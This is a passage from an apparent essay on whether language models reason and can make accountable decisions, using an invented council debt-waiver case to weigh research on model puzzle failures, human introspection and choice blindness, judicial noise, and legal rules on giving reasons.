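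Stitching together plausible steps would almost never produce a long, correct proof. If a proof has 200 steps and a model picks plausible steps that are each correct half the time, the chance of getting them all right is 1 in 2^200, or about 1 in 10^60, which is too low for trying and checking to succeed. So something in a model that writes such proofs must make correct steps far more likely than plausible wrong ones, even in combinations nobody has tried. Kambhampati could call this very good retrieval. But mathematicians also work mostly with steps they learned from others, and Koplow and colleagues define reasoning as finding and assessing ways to combine known operations. A definition of reasoning that excludes recombination guided by whether the steps hold together would also exclude much of human mathematics.

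Whether the model reasons "like a human would", as Bubeck says, is a further question. Bubeck points out that OpenAI released the model's chain of thought and that the model did not use a proof-checking program. But the company released a summary that two experts had rewritten with the help of another model, so outsiders cannot compare the original with a mathematician's notes. A correct result doesn't settle the question either, since a model can reach it by an unfamiliar method. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, adds two-digit numbers in a way that schools don't teach. Bubeck seems less interested in this question than the quotation suggests, and told Quanta Magazine that it is "more productive to talk about what they can do".

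### Where long chains of steps fail

A year before the geometry result, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), by a team at Apple, reported that reasoning models fail completely on some children's puzzles. The team chose four puzzles whose size they could increase without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2^n − 1 moves. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with somebody else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there. The other two puzzles involved jumping checkers and stacking blocks. The models included o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a simulator checked every move.

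Accuracy fell as the puzzles grew and then dropped to nearly zero. On the Tower of Hanoi, the decline began at seven or eight disks. Near that point the models also wrote less intermediate text, though they were well below their length limit. Giving them the solution algorithm did not help, even though they then only had to carry it out. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities.

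Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply that credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, found a serious mistake in *The Illusion of Thinking*. River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, so the models had scored zero on puzzles that cannot be solved. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) states that N pairs can cross in a boat that holds k people only if k is at least 4 or N is at most 2k − 1. Lawsen also objected that long Tower of Hanoi solutions approach the limit on how much a model can write. When Lawsen asked instead for a short program that would print the moves for 15 disks, several models wrote one that worked.

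Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible crossings and the largest towers, but much of their argument still holds. Models already failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves. A lack of output space cannot explain the Tower of Hanoi results either. By Lawsen's own calculation, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 or 13 disks, and most models' accuracy had collapsed before nine. Lawsen suggests that the models chose to stop early. But with eight disks, the first illegal move typically came at around move 40 of 255, and stopping early does not explain an illegal move. The program for 15 disks is also weak evidence, because writing it is a standard programming exercise and the training data probably contains many copies of the answer.

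Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, offer another explanation, that small errors accumulate. A model that gets each move right 99.99% of the time has only a 44% chance of completing the 8,191 moves for 13 disks. *LEAD* (2026), a later study of the same kind of puzzle, likewise notes that models often fail at carrying out a plan rather than at making one. Accumulated error is probably part of the explanation, and it fits the finding that the algorithm didn't help, but a constant error rate doesn't fit all the results. If the first error comes at about move 40, a model with a constant error rate would finish the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, only about half the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet finished it almost every time. Its moves must have become less reliable as the puzzle grew, although the rule for choosing them was the same.

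Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that the Apple results were "wrong". Bubeck attributed them to a peculiarity in the training of older models and said that models from GPT-5.5 on "do not suffer from this issue". Bubeck thought the experiments were worth repeating, but the article reports no figures for the newer models. Planning tests by Corrêa and colleagues provide some support for Bubeck's view, since Gemini 3.1 Pro matched dedicated planning software without using tools.

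Koplow and colleagues provide evidence on the other side. Like Apple's puzzles, their task lets the researchers increase the number of steps while the rules stay the same. A hidden formula consists of many terms, each with a switch and three of 12 input bits. A term counts when its switch is on and its three bits are all 1, and the output depends on whether the number of terms that count is odd or even. The model receives the terms found so far and 32 rows of examples, and has to identify the next term. With 127 known terms, about half of them switched on in each row, the task requires about 2,000 small checks before the search for the new term can begin. A random guess has a 1 in 220 chance of being correct.

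Koplow and colleagues ran this on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, both newer than the models addressed by GPT-5.5-era criticism. Four of the failures listed in the table for Sol with code at 255 terms were server errors.

| Known terms | Sol, no code | Opus, no code | Sol, with code | Opus, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
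| 255 | 1 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 44 of 50 | 49 of 50 |

Bubeck may still be right about Apple's puzzles, but the general pattern of collapse has not disappeared. The table also shows that the same models succeed when they can write a program and run it. Shojaee and colleagues reject tools as a way to measure reasoning, and compare them to software in an exam on integration by hand. The comparison works for the Tower of Hanoi, where a model can copy a known program. It works less well here, because the formulas are random and the model has to turn an unfamiliar task into correct instructions. That requires some grasp of the problem, even if the computer then does the tedious part. An officer who uses a calculator for Mrs Lowe's arithmetic is still exercising judgement about her case. In practice, a council shouldn't let a model do long calculations in prose.

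### Right answers from unintended rules

A model can also reach a right answer through reasoning that will give wrong answers later. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, tested this at the Santa Fe Institute with 480 puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The researchers asked OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 for the rule as well as the answer, then compared the models' rules with ones that people had given in an earlier study.

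In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, then by the number that stood for their colour, and remove the first two. This rule fitted all the examples but gave the wrong answer on the new grid. In another puzzle, the answer was the colour in the middle, and Claude reached it with a rule about which colours occurred least often.

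When the models received the grids as numbers and could run code, o3 solved 75.6% of the puzzles, against 73% for people. But about 27% of o3's correct answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule, as did about 27% of Gemini's, about 19% of Claude's and about 7% of people's. When the models received pictures instead, o3 solved only 29.2% of the puzzles but stated the intended rule for 40.0%, so it often found the rule but could not apply it.

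The comparison with people is not quite fair, as Beger and colleagues partly acknowledge. The people saw pictures, so a rule about colour numbers could not have occurred to them, and the researchers could not classify about 19% of the rules behind people's correct answers. A stated rule may also differ from whatever produced the answer, although it matched the submitted grid in over 90% of the cases the researchers examined. Most of o3's correct answers did not involve a shortcut. The study does establish that a model can score similarly to people while using a different mix of rules.

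Gemini's rule also involves reasoning. Sorting shapes by two properties and removing the first two is a fairly elaborate inference from the examples, but it uses the wrong concept. A model could make the same mistake with official decisions. Suppose it learns from old files in which every claimant who got a waiver was in hardship and also had less than £1,000 in savings. It might learn to test for savings instead of hardship, match the officers' decisions on every old case, and then refuse Mrs Lowe because of the £2,000 for the headstone.

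In November 2026, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues followed this up in *ConceptARC at Scale* with 1,600 new puzzles and ten test grids for each, which makes it harder to succeed with a rule that only happens to fit. They tested open models, not the leading commercial ones. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the grids right, but every model got all ten right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. Qwen would have got all ten right on about 1% of the puzzles if its successes had been scattered at random, and on 63% if it had either fully grasped each rule or missed it entirely. So the models seem to grasp some rules properly and others only in part.

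Mondorf and colleagues also found that, inside the models, puzzles were grouped by the operation involved, such as moving or recolouring an object, even when the grids looked quite different. This counts against the idea that the models respond only to surface patterns. But researchers can sometimes read information from a model that the model doesn't use. *Where's the Plan?* (2026), a study of rhyming, therefore distinguishes places where a rhyme can be read from places where replacing the model's internal state changes the rhyme. The puzzle groups show that the operation can be read from the models, but not whether the models use that information.

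### From proofs to waivers

The mathematical results refute the claim that a system cannot reason merely because it was trained to predict text. They are much weaker evidence that such a system can decide whether Mrs Lowe should repay. OpenAI argues that the ability to keep a complicated argument coherent will also be useful in biology, engineering and medicine. In those fields, a failed experiment or a patient who doesn't recover can reveal a mistake. But if the council refuses the waiver and Mrs Lowe repays in full, the fact that she could pay doesn't show that she should have had to.

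A model that reasons well could help directly with some of the officer's work. It could apply the hardship test, detect that the letter gives two different dates for the death, or flag that the council is following a blanket policy its guidance forbids. These tasks resemble mathematics in that whether something is a mistake doesn't depend on who checks it. The rest of the decision is unlike mathematics because the officer has to find out what the savings are for and decide how much that matters, whereas the premises of a theorem are fixed before the proof begins.

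In mathematics, a false theorem has no valid proof, so a model that gets better at constructing valid proofs gets better at reaching the truth. But a well-argued letter could either refuse or grant Mrs Lowe's request, and a more capable model would write a better letter for either decision. Mitchell told Quanta Magazine that we want "the right answer for the right reason", and not only in fields where somebody can check the answer. The Dallas experiment suggests that researchers could look for the reason by trying to find the features that represent Mrs Lowe's bereavement, suppressing them, and seeing whether the 0.58 probability of "not" changes. If it stayed at 0.58, that would be evidence that the bereavement had little to do with the choice, even if the letter went on to mention it sympathetically.

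## The view that human judgement is also less reasoned than it sounds

Nobody can suppress an officer's thought of the bereavement to see whether the officer would still refuse. The council has to rely on the reasons the officer gives, and many psychological experiments suggest that people are often wrong about why they made a decision.

People also explain their choices by reasons that did not produce them, as critics say the model may have done in its letter. An officer might refuse Mrs Lowe because he dislikes the tone of her request, and only then notice the £2,000 and cite it as the reason. If this is common, contrasting human reasoning with machine pattern-matching means comparing an ideal person with a real machine. The parity argument is that any test that disqualifies the model as a judge should also be applied to the officer, who may fail it too.

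### Explaining one's own choices

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, yet nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had influenced them when asked.

In another experiment, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean–moon" and later named a detergent. Across eight tests of this kind, learning the pairs raised the share of expected answers, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. The students remembered the pairs but gave other reasons for their answers, such as that their mothers used Tide. In a third experiment, students watched a teacher with a European accent behave either warmly or coldly. Those who saw the cold version found his accent and appearance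 irritating and said that this had made them dislike him, when in fact their dislike had made the accent irritating.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain such choices by applying everyday theories about what would plausibly cause them, not by observing the actual causes. For example, 86% of the students who read a John Updike passage about a baby's messy crib said it had added to the emotional impact of the excerpt, although leaving it out made no measurable difference. Students who had read the version without the passage predicted about the same effect as its readers reported, so the readers' reports contained little that an outsider could not have guessed. On this account, people are right about their reasons only to the extent that the real cause is obvious and plausible.

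Nisbett and Wilson say they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. Most of their experiments also compare groups, which limits what they show about any one person. If the word pairs raised the expected answers from 10% to 20%, about half of the students who gave those answers would have given them anyway, and their explanations may have been correct.

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed that people can give reasons for choices they did not make. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. In three of the 15 rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph and asked why they had chosen it. People noticed the swap at once in 13% of these rounds, and in at most 26% when later suspicions were counted. Their explanations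 were as detailed, emotional and confident as those for real choices, and some cited features that only the rejected face had. The researchers called this choice blindness. Hall (2010) reports a similar result for jam and tea, where people caught no more than a third of the swaps.

In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) extended the method to moral opinions. They stopped 160 people in a park and had them rate 12 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Some people rated general principles and others rated current controversies, such as whether governments should monitor email to fight crime. A hidden paper slip then reversed the meaning of two statements while leaving the ratings in place. When asked to explain their answers, 69% of participants accepted at least one reversal, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of their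 original view at least once. People with stronger views on a statement were more likely to notice its reversal, but 31% of reversals went unnoticed even when the original rating was a 1 or a 9.

These results are strong evidence about how people explain a decision they believe they made, but weaker evidence about how they made the original decision, because the swap came afterwards. An officer might refuse Mrs Lowe a waiver because of her savings, and still fluently defend granting it if somebody altered the file to show that the officer had done so. It was also partly reasonable for people to accept the altered form, since it looked like a reliable record and most of the statements have respectable arguments on both sides.

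### Verdicts without reasons

According to the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's social intuitionist model, a quick intuition usually settles a moral question, and conscious reasoning mostly defends that verdict. The best-known evidence is a 2000 study in which Haidt, Björklund and Murphy interviewed 31 students about a story in which two adult siblings, Julie and Mark, have sex once. They use contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. According to Stanley (2019), 20% of the students initially said this was OK, and only 32% did after an interviewer rebutted their objections. Many of the rest said they could not explain why it was wrong but knew that it was. Haidt and colleagues called this "moral dumbfounding".

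Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, suspected that students did not believe the story. They asked 24 students to rate, from 0 to 100, how believable it was that the relationship would not suffer, and the average rating was 25. They then ran a similar interview with 28 students, of whom 21 disapproved of the siblings' actions. Fifteen of the 21 at some point endorsed a statement that they had no strong reason but felt the actions were wrong, yet all 21 expected the actions to have bad consequences. Most of those asked about this inconsistency had a reason but had stopped giving it because, they said, they felt pressed to answer as if no harm were possible.

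In a final study of 53 students, Royzman and colleagues looked for people who truly lacked a reason. Only 14 both accepted that the siblings would come to no harm and thought that breaking a moral norm is acceptable if it harms nobody. Four of these had still said the act was not OK. In interviews, two changed an answer to remove the contradiction, and a third said the answer had described society's view. That left one dumbfounded student, whom the researchers count as 1 in 53.

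That figure makes dumbfounding look rarer than the study can establish, because 39 of the 53 had a supporting belief and so could not have counted as dumbfounded. Royzman and colleagues also allow that some people may have expected harm because they already thought the act wrong. Those people would have had a reason, but they would have reached the verdict first, much as Haidt proposed. In two of the studies in *Searching for moral dumbfounding*, McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2017) found dumbfounding rates of 20% and 16% on a narrow measure, and 32% and 24% when they also counted bare declarations that an act was wrong. The paper also notes that Haidt's original study never appeared in a peer-reviewed journal.

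So dumbfounding probably happens, but much less often than the original 68% suggests. It may also have little to do with cases like Mrs Lowe's, because Uhlmann and Zhu found it more likely when people judged an offensive but harmless act than when they judged a harmful one. An officer whose file covers hardship, fault and savings will have plenty of reasons to give, and the greater risk is that one of them will fit whatever the officer decides.

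The choice-blindness results also pose a problem for Haidt's view. As Hall and colleagues point out, if gut feelings settle moral questions, the reversed statements should have felt wrong. Dumbfounded students kept their verdict even when their reasons failed, but participants in the park found new reasons to support a verdict that somebody had reversed. Both findings count against the idea that people's stated reasons show what led to their judgements, but they do not fit a single explanation of what does lead to them.

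### Reasons for other people

Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber offer an explanation for why people might be much better at defending a view than at reporting where it came from. In a 2011 article and their book *The Enigma of Reason* (2017), they argue that reasoning evolved to help people justify themselves, persuade others, and assess what others say before accepting it. On this view, a person who looks only for points in favour of their own side is using reasoning for one of its normal purposes, since the other side will look for the objections. They expect people to be lax with their own arguments and stricter with other people's, and to do better on logical problems when they discuss them. Groups do solve some well-known logic puzzles far more often than individuals.

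On this theory, the letter to Mrs Lowe is the officer's case for the decision, written for an audience, not a record of the officer's thinking. But the theory only partly supports the parity argument. Persuasion would be pointless if listeners could not tell good reasons from bad ones and change their minds, so Mercier and Sperber have to accept that people do respond to reasons, at least when they hear other people's arguments.

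Professionals given the same case often reach different decisions, according to evidence collected in *Noise* (2021) by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. This weakness in human judgement does not depend on anyone being wrong about their own mind. In one study from the book, 208 American federal judges considered the same 16 invented criminal cases and all agreed to impose a prison sentence in only three.

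Kahneman and colleagues separate this scatter, which they call noise, from bias, the average error. The mean squared error equals bias² + noise². Suppose the right amount to recover from Mrs Lowe were £600, and one officer would take £400 and another £1,000. Their average is £700, so the bias is £100. Each officer's amount is £300 from that average, so the noise is £300. The mean squared error is 100² + 300², or 100,000. In a real waiver case nobody knows the right amount, but a council could still measure the noise by giving several officers the same file.

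Two officers who disagree may both know exactly why they decided as they did, because one may give hardship more weight. Occasion noise, which is Kahneman and colleagues' term for one person deciding the same case differently at different times, is more troubling for the officer's letter. If an officer would refuse Mrs Lowe on a bad morning and grant the waiver on a good one, the reasons in the letter cannot fully explain the refusal, since the officer had the same reasons available on the good morning. The hypothetical language model, which writes "not" with a probability of 0.58, has the same problem, though a developer can make it pick the most likely word every time.

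### When people do know their reasons

Recent research has found much better self-knowledge than Nisbett and Wilson's work would suggest. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) gave people 100 choices between two homes to rent, or between two films. A table listed nine features of each option, such as size and kitchen quality. The researchers used the choices to estimate how much weight each person had given to each feature, then asked the person to report those weights. The average correlation between reported and estimated weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films, where 1 is a perfect match in how the weights rise and fall and 0 is no relationship. Decision scientists and others in the field, 147 in all, had predicted 0.44 for homes.

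Some of this accuracy was easy to achieve, because about half the participants in the home studies had relied on a single feature. Without them, the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82. To test whether people were just guessing from their own behaviour, Morris and colleagues showed other participants all of one person's choices and paid them to work out the weights. These observers scored lower than the people who had made the choices, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. So the choosers knew something that the choices alone did not reveal, although they may have drawn on general knowledge of their own tastes as well as on introspection. The choosers were worse at describing how they had combined the features. Between 35% and 47% identified the full method correctly, compared with about 17% expected by chance.

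These results are compatible with Nisbett and Wilson's. Morris and colleagues listed every feature in a table and told people beforehand to notice how they were choosing. Nisbett and Wilson studied influences that nobody would list, such as an item's position in a row. People seem to report fairly well on features they deliberately weigh, and badly on influences they do not think of as reasons. Morris and colleagues suggest testing whether people can report the effect of subtle visual cues, which would study both kinds of influence in one experiment. They also warn that people may be less accurate about social choices, where they have a motive not to notice a bias.

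Even when the features are listed for them, people vary in how accurately they report what influenced their decisions. In *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, a study of parents choosing schools, the weights implied by parents' choices correlated on average only about 0.4 with the importance they said each feature had. About 16% of their decisions would have been different if they had used the weights they reported. An officer might therefore know that the savings counted heavily against Mrs Lowe and have no idea that her surname, or her file being the last of the day, had counted too.

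### People and models on similar tests

In some experiments, people and language models explain similar choices. The earliest, *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?* (2023), is mainly of historical interest. It described a person and asked whether the person was more likely to be an artist or an artist who likes to read. The second can't be more likely, because every artist who likes to read is an artist. GPT-3.5 chose it in 18 of 20 trials and people in 10 of 20, and both defended it in similar ways. But GPT-3.5 had learned from text in which people explain themselves, so it might produce human-sounding defences whatever caused its answer.

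Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, ran a test more like the one with homes and films. They invented 100 characters, gave each one random weights for a type of purchase, and trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, two models from 2024, on examples of the characters' choices that never included the weights. They then asked the models, in separate conversations, to choose for each character and to report the weights they were using. Later, they trained the models on correct reports for some characters and tested them on others.

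| Source | Who reported | Type of choice | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | People | Homes | 0.80 and 0.86 |
| Morris and colleagues | People | Films | 0.57 |
| Plunkett and colleagues | GPT-4o | Learned preferences | 0.54 |
| Plunkett and colleagues | GPT-4o mini | Learned preferences | 0.50 |
| Plunkett and colleagues | GPT-4o, trained to report | Learned preferences | 0.74 |
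| Plunkett and colleagues | GPT-4o mini, trained to report | Learned preferences | 0.75 |

Plunkett and colleagues suggest that models can report their weights about as accurately as people, but the figures are too different to establish that. The human figures average correlations calculated separately for each person, while the model figures pool the weights of all the characters. The people could also think back over the 100 choices they had just made, which the models could not do, but nobody had trained the people to report their weights.

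It is also unclear how the models reported their preferences. Versions that had not learned the preferences could not guess them, so the reports depended on the training. But as *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) explains, that training may have stored a fact such as "this character likes high ceilings" alongside the tendency to choose them. The model could then repeat the fact without monitoring its own decision. Plunkett and colleagues accept this possibility.

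The closest comparison is a test of choice blindness in Wu (2026), *Aligning to Illusions*. Wu asked 50 people to choose the better of two AI-written answers, as the raters who help to train language models do. On some trials, the next page showed the rejected answer as the one they had selected, and they missed 91% of these swaps. One person chose an answer that correctly linked Lucifer's title, "morning star", to the planet Venus, then praised the swapped answer, which called Lucifer a planet, as "specific and accurate".

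Wu then told 15 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o mini, that they had preferred the answer they had rejected. Nine accepted this in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six in 4% to 33%. The models accepted the false claim far less often than people did, but they could still see both answers and their own earlier reasons, while the people could see only the swapped answer. When Wu had the models choose without giving reasons, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, though six models still rejected almost every false claim. When Wu described the models' choice correctly but pushed them to change it, they did so at a median rate of 91.4% across 13 models. Wu did not put people under the same pressure, so the experiment cannot show whether people or models are more easily swayed.

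### What shared failures leave open

People and models can make similar mistakes without working in the same way. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), a study of software that puts a model's internal states into words, draws a parallel with mistaken human introspection but adds that the mechanisms are different. The parity argument does answer one objection. If people can weigh considerations and still misreport them, a model's inaccurate explanation does not prove that it weighed nothing. But this is no reason to think that the model did weigh Mrs Lowe's hardship. If a council discovered that its officers were inventing their reasons, it would have reason to check their work more carefully, but it would have no new reason to trust the model.

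People may also have advantages that these experiments were not designed to detect, such as memory of making the decision. In both Johansson's and Wu's experiments, some people who had missed a swap gave reasons that fitted their original choice, so some trace of it remained. But Nisbett and Wilson describe students who changed their opinion after writing an essay against it and then recalled having held the new opinion all along. This evidence also doesn't show that remembering a decision improves the next one. A stored transcript would be a more reliable record for both the officer and the model.

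Another is having something at stake. In the park, people with strong opinions were more likely to notice reversals, as were politically active people when the statements concerned current controversies. This is evidence about how well people know their own opinions, not about how good those opinions are. Having something at stake can also make a decision worse, as when the officer refuses Mrs Lowe in order to meet a monthly target.

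There is better evidence on having to give reasons. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the research in 1999 and concluded that having to give reasons can make people think more carefully and self-critically, but only under particular conditions. People need to know before they form a view that they will have to justify it, and their audience should be well informed and interested in how they decided, with opinions they don't know. Someone who has already committed to a view tends to defend it. An officer who expects a neutral colleague to examine the file may therefore decide more carefully than one who learns of the examination after sending the letter. Telling a model that a reviewer will read its answer might change the text too, but the research on people doesn't show whether this would improve a council's decision.

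An officer could learn from blame only if it followed the right mistakes. Claimants may complain about a harsh refusal, but someone who receives an undeserved waiver is unlikely to object. Lerner and Tetlock also found that holding people to account for results, rather than for how they decided, can make them persist with a failing course of action. A model may learn nothing from blame. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six recent models had to explain their mistakes in guessing writers' ages, but each session began with no memory of the others. An officer remembers being overruled, but may only learn to write refusals that are harder to overturn.

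## The view that a judgement needs someone who can answer for it

On the fourth view, a judgement differs from a calculation because somebody can be held to account for it. If an officer wrongly refuses Mrs Lowe a waiver, she can hold the officer to account, even though the officer may learn little from the mistake. People who take this view can accept that language models reason well and that officials often misreport their own reasons. They would still hold that nobody has judged her case until somebody commits to a decision, is prepared to defend it to her, and will change it if the defence fails.

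### Reckoning and judgment

In *Reckoning and Judgment*, a talk on the theme of his 2019 book, the late philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith used "reckoning" for the calculative rationality that computers excel at. The term covers both older AI programs built from hand-written rules and newer ones that learn from data. The University of Toronto, in its summary of the book, describes judgment as "dispassionate, deliberative thought grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action".

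Smith used "commitment" to mean something like holding oneself to the world rather than to a description of it. It can't mean strong feeling, since judgement is dispassionate. Suppose Mr Lowe has died, but in March the council's file still lists him as living at the address. A program processes the entry "partner: yes". An officer who hears about the funeral knows that the entry is about a man, that he is dead, and that the file has to change. A developer could add a check against the register of deaths, but on this account the program would only be comparing two records, and only a person would understand that both were about Mr Lowe. Commitment also extends to consequences. Smith drew on the philosopher John Haugeland, who complained that computers "don't give a damn".

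Philosophy Now's *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence by Brian Cantwell Smith* explains that, on this view, the barrier to judgment is not a lack of computing power. A more accurate score might be very useful, but it would still be reckoning. Smith worried that people would rely on reckoning where a situation calls for judgment, and would come to expect only reckoning from one another.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Judgment* (2023), an essay in the journal Ethics & International Affairs, objects that this idea of judgment is highly idealised. It may be a suitable standard for intelligence, but it gives less guidance than Smith thought about when to use AI. The essay also points out that people worried about calculation displacing judgment long before AI. An officer with 40 files to clear and a recovery target to meet probably falls short of Smith's standard on most days,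 but the council still has to make decisions. To be usable, the view has to specify what a person must do for a decision to count as theirs.

### Why a judge may not hand over the decision

In 2024 the American judge Kevin Newsom heard an insurance case that depended on whether installing an in-ground trampoline was "landscaping". Newsom suggested that language models, which learn from large amounts of everyday text, might help show what ordinary people mean by such words. A later case concerned whether a robber who pointed a gun at a cashier had "physically restrained" the cashier. Newsom prompted three models to define the phrase. Their outputs consistently described it as requiring tangible force, which agreed with the dictionaries and with Newsom's own intuition. Newsom concluded that the robber should not have received a longer sentence for restraining a victim.

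Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein (2026), in *Generative Misinterpretation*, argue that language models are not yet fit for use by judges, and Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) make an empirical case against recent attempts to use them. Improvements in the models might remove these objections. The argument Pruss and Allen (2025) make in *Against AI Jurisprudence* would still apply however much models improved, because they assume for most of the article that a model could accurately predict ordinary people's answers.

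A well-known example is a park sign that reads "no vehicles in the park". One dictionary definition of a vehicle, a means of carrying something, would cover a baby's pushchair. To decide whether the sign bans pushchairs, a judge has to choose what to take into account: the word alone, what people usually do in parks, or the harm the rule is meant to prevent. That choice may settle the case, and the judge cannot derive it from any amount of data about how people talk. Lawyers also define ordinary meaning as what the words convey to a reasonable reader. That reader is hypothetical, so nobody can survey them, and calling a reading reasonable partly endorses it.

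Christoph Engel and Richard McAdams tried different prompts on ChatGPT until its answers about vehicles came close to those in a survey of people. Pruss and Allen object that this was not a discovery about meaning, because Engel and McAdams had already decided which answers were correct and adjusted the prompts to reproduce them. If every judge used the same prompt and model, rulings might become more consistent. But whoever wrote the prompt and built the model would be making the choices that judges make now, and those choices would be harder for anyone else to see.

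Chief Justice John Roberts once asked in court whether a poll of 100 ordinary English speakers would be the best way to settle such questions. Pruss and Allen reply that a judge who handed the decision to a poll, or to a model used in place of one, would violate the duty to decide the case. Tossing a coin would also remove the judge's bias, but it would not be judging either. This objection applies to 100 real people as much as to a machine, so unlike the claim that models only imitate reasoning, it does not depend on how language models work.

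People who hold this view would let a judge ask a model what "vehicle" means and treat the answer as flawed evidence, like a dictionary entry, but would never let the judge ask it whether the parent with the pushchair broke the rule. In practice, the two questions are hard to separate. Once Newsom had accepted that restraint requires tangible force, and everyone agreed that the robber had only pointed a gun, there was little left to decide. The conclusion was Newsom's own because Newsom had grounds for it other than the model's answer and set them out in an opinion that other lawyers could criticise.

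Pruss and Allen's argument rests on the American constitution, so it applies to a British council only by analogy. But the analogy is fairly close, since the law lets the council decide whether to waive Mrs Lowe's debt, and somebody has to make that decision. Her officer could ask a model which circumstances councils usually treat as exceptional. But if the officer asked it whether to waive the debt and signed whatever it answered, nobody would have made the decision.

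### What official reasons are for

If an officer does decide, the letter of reasons need not be an accurate account of the officer's thinking, and courts have seldom treated it as one. In *Doody* (1993), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, ruled that the Home Secretary had to tell life prisoners the reasons for the minimum terms he had set. Without them, the prisoners could not tell whether he had made a mistake a court could correct. Mrs Lowe needs reasons for the same purpose. If the letter cites her £2,000, she can reply that the money is for a headstone. If it never mentions hardship, she can ask a court to review the refusal on the ground that the council ignored something relevant.

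American courts explicitly separate the reasons given for a decision from the psychology of the person who made it. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the Supreme Court disapproved of questioning an official about the thinking behind a decision. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), it held that courts must assess an agency's decision on the grounds the agency gave for it, so the agency's lawyers cannot save the decision with a better argument they think of later. English courts take a similar approach. In *Ermakov* (1995), Westminster council had refused to house a homeless family and given its reasons in a letter. When the family challenged the refusal, an official swore that the true reasons were different, and the Court of Appeal did not let the council rely on them.

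On this understanding, reasons are more like a commitment than a report. The council has to stand by what it told Mrs Lowe, and the next widow can ask why it treated her differently. The *Ermakov* rule is especially useful where officials use language models, since a model can write a new defence of any decision within seconds. The rule doesn't stop an officer from sending a letter that a model drafted, but the officer has to adopt the reasons as the council's own, and can't honestly do that without checking that they are true and enough to justify refusing.

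Courts do sometimes consider the causal basis of a decision. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the US Supreme Court rejected the government's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census, because the evidence showed that the reason was contrived. English courts can also overturn a decision that an official made for an improper purpose. An officer who refuses Mrs Lowe only to meet a monthly target may therefore be acting unlawfully, even if the letter is sound. She would need evidence of that motive, such as an email from the officer's manager.

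### When the person responsible cannot assess the output

All this assumes that the officer can tell a good draft from a bad one. If the officer has two minutes for each file, no access to the evidence and no idea how the score works, naming the officer as the decision-maker changes nothing for Mrs Lowe. It may make things worse by giving the council somebody to blame.

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, studied accidents involving automated systems and the press coverage that followed. A moral crumple zone is a person who had little control over an automated system but takes the blame for an accident and so protects the system, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Memex's *Moral crumple zones*, which comes from an Observer column, applies the term to the operators at Three Mile Island, the pilots of a crashed Air France plane and the safety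 driver in an Uber car. At Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, a valve stuck open in 1979 while a control room light suggested it had closed. The operators took much of the blame, although the light showed only that the system had sent the command to close the valve. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company.

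People who hold the fourth view can reply that a signature is not a judgement if the signer was in no position to refuse it. Smith would call it reckoning with a name attached, and Pruss and Allen would say that the officer had handed over the decision. Elish's complaint that blame falls on the wrong person also implies that somebody else deserves more of it. In Mrs Lowe's case, that might be the manager who bought the program, set the threshold at 0.60 and allowed two minutes for each file.

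I find no flaw in the first part of this reply, but it has a price.

 

Whether a person can answer for a decision depends on whether they have the knowledge, time and authority to reach a different one. Experiments are needed to find out whether reviewers who have all three catch enough mistakes. Lawmakers face the same difficulty, and recent rules try to specify what a person must know and be able to do before a decision counts as human.

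### The GDPR and the two credit-score rulings

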